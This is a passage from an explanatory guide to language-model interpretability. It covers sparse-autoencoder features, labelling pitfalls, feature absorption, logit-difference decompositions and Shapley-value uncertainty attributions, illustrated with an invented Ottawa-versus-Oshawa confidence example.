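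Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of, say, a sport and then name it. When they swapped the direction for the model's choice with another item's, such as "Soccer" with "Rugby", the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They also built ordinary concept vectors by averaging and subtracting, and separated the part of each vector that a few lens directions could express from the rest. That part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it still worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest of the vector at the same size. Most of a supervised direction, such as one for "capital city" found by averaging, may therefore have little to do with what the model is about to output.

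The lens covers only single tokens, which seriously limits its use for the Ottawa explanation. "Capital" is often one token, but it also means money and upper-case letters, and no token means "sounds like Oshawa". The lens is better for following Ottawa and Oshawa as candidate answers, if each name is one token, than for finding the concepts behind them.

The last option is to use a model designed to be explained. A concept-bottleneck model passes its computation through a layer of named concepts before it produces an output. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built a language model of this kind called Steerling-8B. Just before the unembedding, it writes its final vector as a sum:

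x = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + remainder

Here kᵢ is the strength of labelled concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is its direction. The terms uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same quantities for concepts the model discovers during training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 labelled concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. Each logit is an exact sum of one term per concept and a remainder term, so there is no separate dictionary to train.

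The sum would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, because Madsen and colleagues define the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over. How much of the prediction passes through the remainder matters more than the exactness, and they randomly drop the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. The sum also doesn't explain why the concepts had the strengths they did.

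Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is a modest loss in performance for anyone choosing a new model, but switching to it doesn't help explain the confidence of a model already in use.

### Choose the layer, the position and the dictionary size

Features mean different things at different layers. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng compared the directions of SAE features with those of input and output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features tended to match input tokens. The share that matched a coherent group of output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, had many such features in its first and last layers and fewer in between. So a rule for choosing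 the layer that works in one model may fail in another.

The Jacobian lens also has a limited useful range: in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers only repeat the coming output.

A simple test from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) can narrow the search. It applies the model's unembedding to the vector at every layer and counts how often the correct answer already ranks first. Running it on a hundred questions about capitals would show where the answers emerge. The concepts that produce the answers should be at or before that depth, and the competition between the names should be visible after it.

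The right token position for measuring a feature depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that changing the vector at a word after layer 17 of 26 had little effect on the model's answer about the word's spelling, because attention had already copied the information to the final position. Similarly, a feature at the "Canada" token might be strong in a late layer but have no influence on the answer, so every reported activation strength should include its layer and position.

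A larger dictionary gives finer features, but it can't supply a concept that the prompt doesn't evoke. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested SAEs of different sizes on 69,182 records of cities, each with a country and a continent. No size reliably revealed a city's continent unless the prompt asked for it. A researcher should therefore look for "capital city" on questions that ask for capitals, not only in passages that mention capitals.

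### From examples to a label

Most labels come from another language model, which summarizes the passages where a feature is strongest. OpenAI used an early version of this procedure on single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and warned that such explanations describe how a neuron's activity correlates with the input text but leave out the neuron's effects later in the network.

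A "capital city" feature on Neuronpedia shows how labels for the same feature can differ. It comes from an SAE at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and is active on 0.029% of tokens. One language model labelled it "locations or cities specifically denoted as 'capital' in the text", and another labelled it "mentions of capital cities". Only the second label implies that the feature should be active on a sentence that mentions Ottawa without calling it a capital.

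The feature's effect on the output suggests a third description. The tokens it promotes most are "city", "metropolitan" and "cities", followed by "skyline", "metro" and "suburb". Only a few fragments further down the list seem related to capitals, such as "Sana", probably the start of Sana'a, the capital of Yemen. A feature that mainly promotes the word "city" might give Ottawa no advantage over Oshawa, even if it is very active.

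A second SAE of the same size, trained on the same layer, has a similar feature on Neuronpedia. Its ten most promoted tokens include "Rome" and "Baghdad", and it is active about a third less often. The measured strength of "the capital-city feature" on a prompt can therefore depend on which SAE the researcher used. Neuronpedia users have submitted several labels for one GPT-2 neuron, including "Capital cities", "city names" and "cities of the world". Those differences matter for the Ottawa question because Oshawa is a city but not a capital.

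Three checks can show which label is right:

1. **Other capitals.** Put a hundred capitals into the same sentence and count how many activate the feature.
2. **Cities that aren't capitals.** Repeat this with places such as Toronto, Sydney and Istanbul, which people often mistake for capitals. Add sentences where "capital" means money.
3. **Outputs.** List the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, then suppress the feature and check whether their logits fall.

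Suppose the feature is active on 90 of 100 capitals and 60 of 100 other cities. It detects 90% of the capitals, but only 60% of the cities that activate it are capitals, so "well-known city" might be a better label. The passages that activate the feature most strongly could still all be about capitals, since they leave out weaker activations. The researcher should also run the checks just before the answer, on questions that ask for a capital without naming it, because a feature that responds to the word "Ottawa" may be inactive while the model is still computing that answer.

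Many features fail the output check. Liu and Deng called a feature "semantic" if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 passed. To test the classification, they set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the logit of each feature's most promoted token changed. Across the layers and models they tested, the median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic features of matched size.

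Reading a feature's outputs from its direction works well when those outputs form a clear group. A feature that fails the test may still be useful, since it may act through later layers. The spelling requirement would also penalize a good capital-city feature, because names like "Rome" and "Baghdad" aren't spelled alike. The "quarter" depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples.

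Better labelling models don't fully solve the problem, because they still work from limited evidence. Madsen and colleagues had people rate labels against lists of associated words. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by people averaged 3.50. But the raters found 17% of the word lists incoherent and another 27% borderline.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels a new feature without using example passages. It inserts the feature's direction into a language model trained to describe such directions in words. The best version agreed with existing labels for 56% of a strictly filtered sample from across the dictionary, and agreement was much lower for features from late layers. The method can provide a useful check on a label, but its training labels came from example passages, so agreement doesn't prove that either label is right.

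A label that predicts a feature's activations very well may still reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

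This is possible because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature active only on the word "capital" could therefore get an excellent score even in an untrained model. A feature active on Paris, Nairobi and Lima, but not on Sydney, is much better evidence of a learned concept. Researchers who train their own SAEs should run the same comparison with a randomised copy of the model.

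### Can a model that reads tokens represent sound?

The other half of the Ottawa explanation needs a feature for similar-sounding names. A model trained only on text can learn a good deal about sound from rhymes, puns, misspellings and pronunciation guides, even though each token is just a number and carries no pronunciation.

In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025), McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo looked for this knowledge in Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a linear probe to predict a word's phonemes, its basic units of sound, from its token's starting vector. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they trained it on random vectors.

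The probe also gave them a direction for each phoneme, which they used to change the model's rhymes. They asked for words that rhyme with "leet" and altered the word's vector:

new vector = old vector + c × (direction of new vowel − direction of old vowel)

As c increased, the model tended to switch from words with the "ee" sound to words with the short "e" of "let". This is good evidence that the model uses the directions when it rhymes.

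McLaughlin and colleagues traced much of the rhyming to a single attention head in layer 12. Copying that head's output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another produced 48% of the full change in the model's preference between the two rhymes, compared with 19% for the next most important component. For "plush", the head promoted tokens including an Arabic letter pronounced "sh", and for "clean" a Hindi token pronounced "een". Spelling can't easily explain this, because neither script shares letters with the English alphabet.

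English words that look alike usually sound alike, so a probe that seems to detect rhyme may be detecting spelling. To control for this, Liao and Shi used only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026). They trained probes to tell 200 of these pairs from 200 pairs that don't rhyme. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for random vectors. Information about sound was usually clearest between 20% and 60% of the model's depth.

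Splitting words into tokens also hides some of their sound from the model. When Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters, which forces the model to process them one at a time, accuracy rose at almost every depth. At 60% of GPT-2's depth, it rose from 66% to 79%. A city name that the tokeniser splits in an awkward place may therefore have a weaker representation of its sound than a common one-token word does.

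These results make a "sounds like" feature plausible, but they don't show that sound affects answers about geography. McLaughlin and colleagues asked for rhymes, and Liao and Shi gave the model pairs of words to compare. Neither study used SAE features, and an SAE might not isolate sound as a feature even where the model represents it.

Ottawa and Oshawa are a poor pair for testing the idea, because they have almost everything in common. Both begin with "O" and end in "awa", and some tokenisers may give them a token in common. Both are also in Ontario, so a feature that seems to respond to their sound may really respond to the province. Other pairs of names separate the explanations better:

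| Names | Similar sound | Similar spelling | Common token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice and Greece | Yes | Little | No |
| Nice and Venice | No | Yes | Usually not |
| San José and San Salvador | First word only | First word only | Yes |
| Ottawa and Oshawa | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

A feature for the sound of "Nice" should be active on "Greece" but not on "Venice", and a feature for its spelling should do the reverse. The prompts have to make clear that "Nice" is the French city, and the researcher should check how the model's tokeniser splits each name. A convincing result would need dozens of such pairs. For Oshawa, the researcher can compare the feature's activity on an invented respelling, such as "Oshuwah", with its activity on Ontario cities that sound nothing like Oshawa, such as Hamilton. If the feature is active on Hamilton but not on the respelling, its label should be "Ontario cities".

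### Why a feature can look weak when the concept is present

Even when a feature has the right label, its low activation strength may reflect the dictionary rather than the model. The best-documented cause is feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Chanin and colleagues discovered it in Gemma 2 2B with a feature for words that start with "S". The feature worked well overall but didn't activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe as the general feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the missing information.

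To confirm that the "short" feature was causing the model's preference for the letter S, they suppressed the feature and found that the preference fell sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, suppressing what was left no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption results from the way SAEs are trained. Ottawa is always a capital, so "capital city" should be present whenever "Ottawa" is. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length one, at right angles to each other, and both are present with strength 1. Representing them with separate features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the training penalty on activation strengths. A single feature that points halfway between them can reproduce the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged feature for its lower penalty, and the "capital city"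 feature ends up not activating on Ottawa.

This could produce a false version of the Ottawa explanation. The researcher would see a weak capital-city feature and conclude that the model's signal was weak, when the signal was in another feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They counted only cases where the general feature didn't activate at all. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also measures partial absorption, where the general feature still activates but a specific feature carries part of its signal. Partial absorption matters even more here because it makes a feature look weak instead of absent. A design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) slows the growth of absorption as dictionaries get larger but doesn't eliminate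 absorption.

Splitting is easier to deal with. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words that start with a capital "L" and a small "l". A "capital city" feature could similarly split into European and American capitals, and a researcher who measured only the European feature would find it weak for Ottawa. To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the best feature alone and then added others one at a time. If a second feature clearly improves the classifier, the two probably represent parts of the same concept.

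A third problem affects TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each vector and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 32 and "capital city" is in 32nd place with a score of 2.0, just ahead of another feature at 1.9. If a small change in wording raises the other feature to 2.1, the strength of "capital city" drops from 2.0 to zero, although its score hasn't changed.

In September 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often this kind of loss occurs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning:

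sensitivity = P( active on the paraphrase | active on the original )

In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. The extra features admitted by a larger k have very similar scores, so small changes reorder them. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared from the paraphrase 94% of the time, and those furthest from it less than 1% of the time. The size of the dictionary made little difference once Huang and colleagues controlled for k. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction could result in less stable features.

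An extra training objective raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points, but many of them remain unstable. The averages also exclude features active less than 0.5% of the time. GPT-2's capital-city feature, active on 0.029% of tokens, is probably much rarer than that. It comes from an SAE that doesn't fix the number of active features, but an equally specific feature in a TopK SAE would need its own test. The researcher should reword the Canada question several times and report how often the feature stays active and its score before the cutoff.

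A probe can help to separate all three problems from a signal that really is weak. If p is a probe's direction for "capital city", scaled to length one, then p · x measures how much of that direction the vector contains, however the SAE divides it among features. In these invented figures, the feature has a strength of 8 on the France question and 2 on the Canada question:

| Question | Feature strength | Probe reading |
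|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 8.5 |
| Canada, if the SAE is misleading | 2 | 8.2 |
| Canada, if the signal is weak | 2 | 2.3 |

The size of the probe reading matters as well as whether the probe classifies the word correctly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines Indonesian verbs whose first letter a probe identified correctly but an SAE feature missed. Absorption accounted for only 1 of 84 verbs with the prefix "ber-" and 6 of 243 with the prefix "meN-". The model encoded the first letter of these verbs weakly, and the inactive feature reflected that weak encoding more accurately than the probe's correct answer did.

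## Turn activation strengths into contributions to confidence

A researcher can use a probe to confirm that the signal for "capital city" was weak on the Canada question, but the probe doesn't measure how much that weakness lowered the model's confidence. A feature's strength is measured in units that depend on the dictionary, while Ottawa's lead over Oshawa is measured in log-odds. To convert one into the other, the researcher needs to know how much one unit of each feature changes the difference between the two cities' logits.

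### Write the log-odds as a sum

The SAE describes the final vector x as a constant, plus each feature's strength fᵢ times its direction dᵢ, plus a remainder. The log-odds of answer A over answer B depend on x only through its dot product with u(A) − u(B), the difference between the two answers' rows of the unembedding, divided by the standard deviation s. Putting the SAE's description in place of x gives:

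log-odds = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + … + remainder

gᵢ = (u(A) − u(B)) · dᵢ / s

Each dᵢ has its mean subtracted, as x does. The feature's projection, gᵢ, is positive if the feature favours A, negative if it favours B, and close to zero if it favours neither. The product fᵢgᵢ is the feature's contribution to the log-odds. The remainder contains the constants, whatever the SAE did not reproduce, and the contributions of any features the researcher chose not to name.

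Interpretability researchers usually call this quantity the logit difference. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), for example, uses it to measure how changes inside a model affect its choice between two names. Projections take little compute. Multiplying a feature's direction by the unembedding gives its direct effect on every token in the vocabulary, which *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calls the direct-logit vector. Subtracting B's entry from A's and dividing the difference by s gives gᵢ.

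The sum is exact for the vector the model produced. Using it to explain or predict the model's confidence requires five assumptions:

1. **The normalisation stays fixed.** Removing a feature also changes s, and the formula ignores that change.
2. **The SAE reads the final vector.** If it reads an earlier layer, the sum leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.
3. **Nothing reshapes the logits afterwards.** Gemma 2 compresses large logits towards a fixed maximum, so for that model the sum describes the logits before compression.
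4. **One token separates the answers.** Each answer is a single token, or the researcher works at the first token where the two differ.
5. **The other features stay as they were.** A prediction about one feature takes the strengths of all the others as given.

Keeping s fixed can cause large errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares two ways of measuring how much each attention head in GPT-2 small adds to the logit of the correct next token. One keeps s fixed, and the other subtracts the head's output and recomputes s. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. In a version of the model without layer normalisation, the results matched exactly.

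That figure is for single logits, and the error should be smaller for log-odds between two close answers. If removing a feature reduces s by 5%, every logit grows by about 5%, which is an error of 0.6 for a logit of 12 and 0.06 for log-odds of 1.15. The researcher can check each case by subtracting the feature from the vector and recomputing s.

### The Ottawa example in numbers

Suppose the SAE finds four features worth naming on the Canada question. All the figures are invented:

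| Feature | Strength | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city" | 2.0 | 0.60 | +1.20 |
| "Canada" | 6.0 | 0.02 | +0.12 |
| "Names that sound like Oshawa" | 5.0 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| "Ontario industrial towns" | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Remainder | | | +0.03 |
| **Total** | | | **0.40** |

Log-odds of 0.40 correspond to 60% confidence in Ottawa. The most active feature, "Canada", contributes almost nothing to the log-odds because both cities are Canadian and the feature raises their logits nearly equally. The "Ontario industrial towns" feature is a twelfth as strong but has a larger effect.

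The table also gives predictions. Without the sound-alike feature, the log-odds would be 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15, and Ottawa would get 76%.

A remainder can be small because large contributions cancel. The +0.03 could come from thirty unnamed features that add a total of 2.00 and another thirty that subtract 1.97, in which case the four named features would be only part of the explanation. The researcher should therefore also report the sum of the absolute values of the unnamed contributions.

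Real models show the same gap between how active a feature is and how much it affects the answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with a probability of 35%. They had used a statistical method to select 39 features whose activity was associated with the model's answers on similar tasks. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed the probability, but setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 40%, even though this changed the model's internal vectors only a quarter as much.

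Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing their results, but their wider tests agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they predicted the effect of removing a feature by multiplying the resulting change in the vector by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each direction. These predictions had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how a feature's activity varied with the output. The contribution fᵢgᵢ is a gradient-based prediction, because at the final layer, with s fixed, the gradient of the log-odds is (u(A) − u(B)) / s.

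*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports a similar result for steering. Features that strongly affect the output are much better at making a model write about a concept than features that respond well to that concept in the input.

### Decide what counts as weak

In the table, "capital city" makes the largest contribution in Ottawa's favour, so it looks like a source of confidence. The original explanation was that its weakness lowered the confidence. Both can be true, because they use different baselines. The table compares the feature with a strength of zero, while "weak" compares it with its usual strength on similar questions:

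cost = (usual strength − strength here) × projection

Suppose the feature's median strength is 4.0 on a hundred questions about other capitals, with the same wording, layer and token position. Compared with that median, its strength of 2.0 on the Canada question lowers the log-odds by (4.0 − 2.0) × 0.60 = 1.20. At the median strength, the log-odds would be 1.60, and Ottawa's probability would be 83%.

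The same formula applies to a feature that is too strong. If the sound-alike feature is normally inactive on questions about capitals, its activation lowered the log-odds by (0 − 5.0) × (−0.15) = 0.75. The weakness of the "capital city" feature therefore lowered the log-odds more than the sound-alike feature did, though you can't see this from a list of contributions alone. With both features at their usual strengths, the log-odds would be 2.35, which is a confidence of 91%.

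The reductions in confidence add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. Correcting the sound-alike alone adds 16 points and correcting "capital city" alone adds 23, but correcting both adds 31 rather than the sum of 39. A statement such as "the sound-alike reduced the model's confidence by 16 points" is therefore true only if everything else stays as it was.

The choice of reference can change the conclusion. If the researcher used only the France question, where the feature had a strength of 8, the calculated reduction would be 3.60 and the predicted confidence 98%. But Paris is one of the easiest capitals, so the feature would seem weak on almost any other question by comparison. Using only questions that the model answers with high confidence would cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

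The spread matters too, because a strength of 2.0 is unremarkable if the feature ranges from 1.5 to 7 on questions the model answers easily. The researcher should also divide each strength by that prompt's s, since a given strength has less effect when s is larger. A fair report would give the median, the range, and the share of reference questions on which the feature was at least as weak as it was for Canada.

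### Why "capital city" can't separate Bucharest from Budapest

Suppose a model gives Bucharest and Budapest similar probabilities when asked for the capital of Romania. Both are capitals, so a general capital-city feature raises both logits by about the same amount. If one unit of the feature adds 0.90 to Bucharest's logit and 0.89 to Budapest's, its projection is the difference, 0.01. Even at a strength of 8, the feature contributes only 0.08 to the gap between the logits. The model's low confidence therefore can't be explained by this feature being weak, even if it is unusually weak. A feature for Romania should matter here because it raises one city's logit more than the other's.

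Ottawa and Oshawa are both in Canada, so the country cancels out and "capital city" separates the two answers. Bucharest and Budapest are both capitals, so "capital city" cancels out and they are separated by country instead. Because a projection depends on the pair of answers, a researcher who changes the pair has to compute it again.

There is evidence that models combine separate signals for the subject and for the kind of answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined how Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They calculated what each part of the model added directly to the logits, and split each attention head's effect by the input words it came from.

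Some heads read mainly the subject and raised the logits of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome, even when the prompt asked about something else. For example, a head that retrieves sports still raised the logit of "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from. Other heads read mainly the relation, here "country", and raised the logits of many possible answers, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. A third group did both. The feed-forward networks at the last position mostly raised the logits of possible answers to the relation. Italy had the highest logit because it was raised both as something associated with the subject and as a possible answer to the relation.

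Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. A model could add 1 if a number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5 for every number. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, although no single step tests for them. Similarly, "Canada" and "capital city" both support Ottawa, while only "Canada" supports Oshawa.

The study also points out that comparing two answers doesn't explain why the model favored that type of answer. Earlier research on how models choose between the names Mary and John measured only the difference between their logits. That difference can explain why the model chose Mary over John, but not why it predicted a name at all. Likewise, the log-odds of Bucharest over Budapest don't explain why the model favored capitals over other words.

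Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written set of facts and studied attention heads and layers instead of SAE features. Later work supports the general idea. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) includes additive mechanisms in its summary of how factual recall works.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) provides the most direct test, using facts that change over time. For example, "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should lead to Real Madrid, and the same prompt with 2020 should lead to Juventus. The year can influence the final position directly or through the tokens of the player's name. Niwa and colleagues blocked each route separately, then both, and measured the right answer's lead over an answer for a different year. In three models, the gains from each route alone summed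 to within 5% of the gain with both open. In a fourth, the sum was 7% below it.

This shows that two sources of information can add up almost exactly, even after an intervention. But the experiment used only one prompt format and facts that the models knew. Both routes carried information about the year, so the result doesn't establish that every pair of concepts adds up this closely.

A weak "capital city" signal in the middle layers could make the model worse at retrieving "Ottawa" from "Canada", as well as adding less to Ottawa's logit at the end. Niwa and colleagues found that the relation in a prompt influences which attention heads read the subject. When they removed what the heads most sensitive to the relation had read from the subject, the model's top answer changed on 52–67% of prompts, compared with 8–12% for randomly chosen heads with contributions of similar size. The sum at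 the final layer includes only what the feature adds there, so the predicted 83% may understate the effect of a stronger signal.

The two kinds of information also reach the last position at different layers. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the vector at the last position from one prompt into another, layer by layer, in four models. Copying from a prompt about France's language into one about France's capital changed the answer to "French" from the middle layers on. Copying from a prompt about Japan's capital changed it to "Tokyo" only 10 to 16 layers later. An SAE in the middle of the model might therefore show a strong "capital city" feature at the answer position before the vector there favors either Ottawa or Oshawa.

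### More rivals and longer answers

When several wrong answers compete, each one needs its own sum. If Lⱼ is Ottawa's log-odds over rival j, then:

p(Ottawa) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ))

Suppose Ottawa leads Oshawa by 0.40, Toronto by 1.4 and Hamilton by 2.4. Its probability is then 50%, compared with 60% when Oshawa is the only rival. Removing the sound-alike feature, which affects only Oshawa, raises it from 50% to 60%. Returning "capital city" to its usual strength instead raises it to 77%, if the feature's projection is 0.60 against all three rivals. With Oshawa as the only rival, the same two changes raised it to 76% and 83%. The more rivals there are, the more a general feature matters compared with one that promotes a single wrong answer.

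No fixed set of contributions adds up to the log-odds of Ottawa against all the other answers combined. But for small changes, a feature's projection against all the other answers is the average of its projections against each one, weighted by their probabilities. Oshawa has about two thirds of the probability that doesn't go to Ottawa, so the sound-alike feature's projection shrinks from −0.15 against Oshawa alone to about −0.10 against all the other answers.

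Answers of several tokens are harder. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed after the model has processed the earlier tokens. Suppose a model splits Ottawa into "O" + "ttawa" and Oshawa into "O" + "sh" + "awa". The sum applies at the second token, where the names first differ. But computing the probability of "awa" requires another run of the model with "Osh" in its input, and Ottawa has no corresponding run.

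If "awa" follows "Osh" with a probability of 95%, ignoring "awa" changes the log-odds by 0.05. If the probability is 20%, the error is 1.6, and most of the probability of "Osh" belongs to names other than Oshawa. The researcher should calculate the probabilities of the complete answers before relying on the first token where they differ.

### Entropy doesn't divide into contributions

The sum works because the log-odds are a linear function of the features. Entropy isn't, so a feature's effect on it depends on which other features are present:

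| Features present | Log-odds | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither "capital city" nor the sound-alike | −0.05 | 0.693 |
| "Capital city" only | 1.15 | 0.552 |
| Sound-alike only | −0.80 | 0.619 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.674 |

Adding the sound-alike raises the entropy by 0.122 if "capital city" is present and lowers it by 0.074 if "capital city" is absent. Neither figure is a better measure of the sound-alike's contribution.

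Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. They were originally a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. To find a player's share, imagine the players joining one at a time, record how much the payoff changes when this player joins, and average over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is a group of players that doesn't include i, n is the number of players, and v is the payoff. With entropy as the payoff, the sound-alike's share is the average of −0.074 and +0.122, or +0.024. The share for "capital city" is −0.043. The two shares add up to −0.019, the difference in entropy between having both features and having neither.

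The shares always add up, but they can make a feature look unimportant when it isn't. The sound-alike's share is only 0.024, although it moves the log-odds by 0.75. Log-odds don't require averaging, because a feature adds the same amount whatever the order, and that amount is its Shapley value.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for models with a fixed list of inputs. In its example, one input determines the average outcome and another determines how widely outcomes vary around it. Ordinary Shapley values explain the prediction, so they give the second input no credit, even though it is the source of all the variation in uncertainty. Shapley values that use entropy as the payoff give the second input a share of the credit.

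The sum of the shares depends on how the method treats missing inputs. In one version, the sum is the information that this case's inputs provide about the outcome. In another, it is the difference between the entropy of this case and the average entropy over all cases. An exact calculation has to consider every subset of the inputs, about a billion subsets for thirty inputs, so in practice researchers approximate.

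*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) applies the idea to language models, with ambiguous phrases in the prompt as the players. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible clarifications of each. A third answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers with the same meaning. A phrase's share is how much clarifying it reduces the entropy of the answers, averaged over the possible sets of other phrases already clarified.

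The averaging matters because phrases depend on one another. In "the man in the suit walked into the bank", learning that the man is a robber also settles that the bank isn't a riverbank. A simpler method, which measures the effect of clarifying one phrase after all the others are clear, would therefore give "bank" no share. The Shapley method distinguished ambiguous inputs from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.78 on two datasets, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 for the best competing methods. The simpler method did no better than guessing. With a different model on one of the datasets, however, an existing method that doesn't separate the phrases did slightly better than the Shapley method (0.65 against 0.64).

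This would help if someone asked for the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state. Like other methods that examine only the input, it can't explain the Canada question.

For longer outputs, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) splits the entropy of a sequence into the entropies of its parts, each given the parts before it. An input's share in the uncertainty of the whole sequence is then the sum of its shares at each step, so the method can show where in the sequence the input matters. Treating each part separately would miss an input that affects only how the parts depend on one another. The paper demonstrates the method on forecasts, not on text.

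None of these three studies uses SAE features as the players. That would be possible at the final layer, where recomputing the entropy without a feature takes only arithmetic.

### Feature gaps: comparing a model with its ideal self

A feature's usual strength is a practical reference, but it depends on which questions the researcher picks. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025; published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference) proposes a theoretical reference, the strength the feature would have if the same model had received the best possible prompt.

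They start from a distribution P*, the probabilities that a model without any gaps in its knowledge or ability would give, and compare it with the actual model's distribution P:

total uncertainty = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

H(P*) is the ideal model's entropy, which is above zero when, for instance, a question has several right answers. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the actual model is from the ideal and is zero when they agree. If the ideal model gives Ottawa 100% and the actual one gives it 60%, the first term is zero and the second is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

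Nobody knows P*, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it with the same model after an ideal prompt. The weights are then identical, and only the internal vectors differ. If h is the actual final vector, h* the ideal one and W the unembedding, they prove that:

KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ 2‖W‖ · ‖h* − h‖

The double bars stand for size. The gap between the vectors can then be written as a sum over features:

h* − h = Σ (βᵢ − αᵢ) vᵢ

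where αᵢ is feature i's actual strength, βᵢ its ideal strength and vᵢ its direction. On this account, a model is uncertain because some of its features are weaker or stronger than they should be, which is close to the Ottawa explanation.

The bound, however, depends only on the length of the gap, so a shortfall in "Canada" counts as much as an equal shortfall in "capital city", even though only "capital city" affects the choice between Ottawa and Oshawa. Multiplying each feature's gap by its projection, (βᵢ − αᵢ)gᵢ, would account for this difference. A researcher could estimate βᵢ by adding a hint to the prompt and measuring the feature again.

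Bakman and colleagues tested the theory on questions about a supplied text and chose three features that they expected to account for most of the gap. Context reliance is whether the model uses the text instead of its own knowledge. Context comprehension is whether it extracts the relevant information. Honesty is whether it avoids giving an answer it represents as false. To find each feature's direction, they ran the model on pairs of prompts and extracted the main pattern in the differences between its internal vectors. For honesty, one prompt in each pair contained "be honest" and the other "be a liar". For comprehension, one prompt had the correct answer added to the text.

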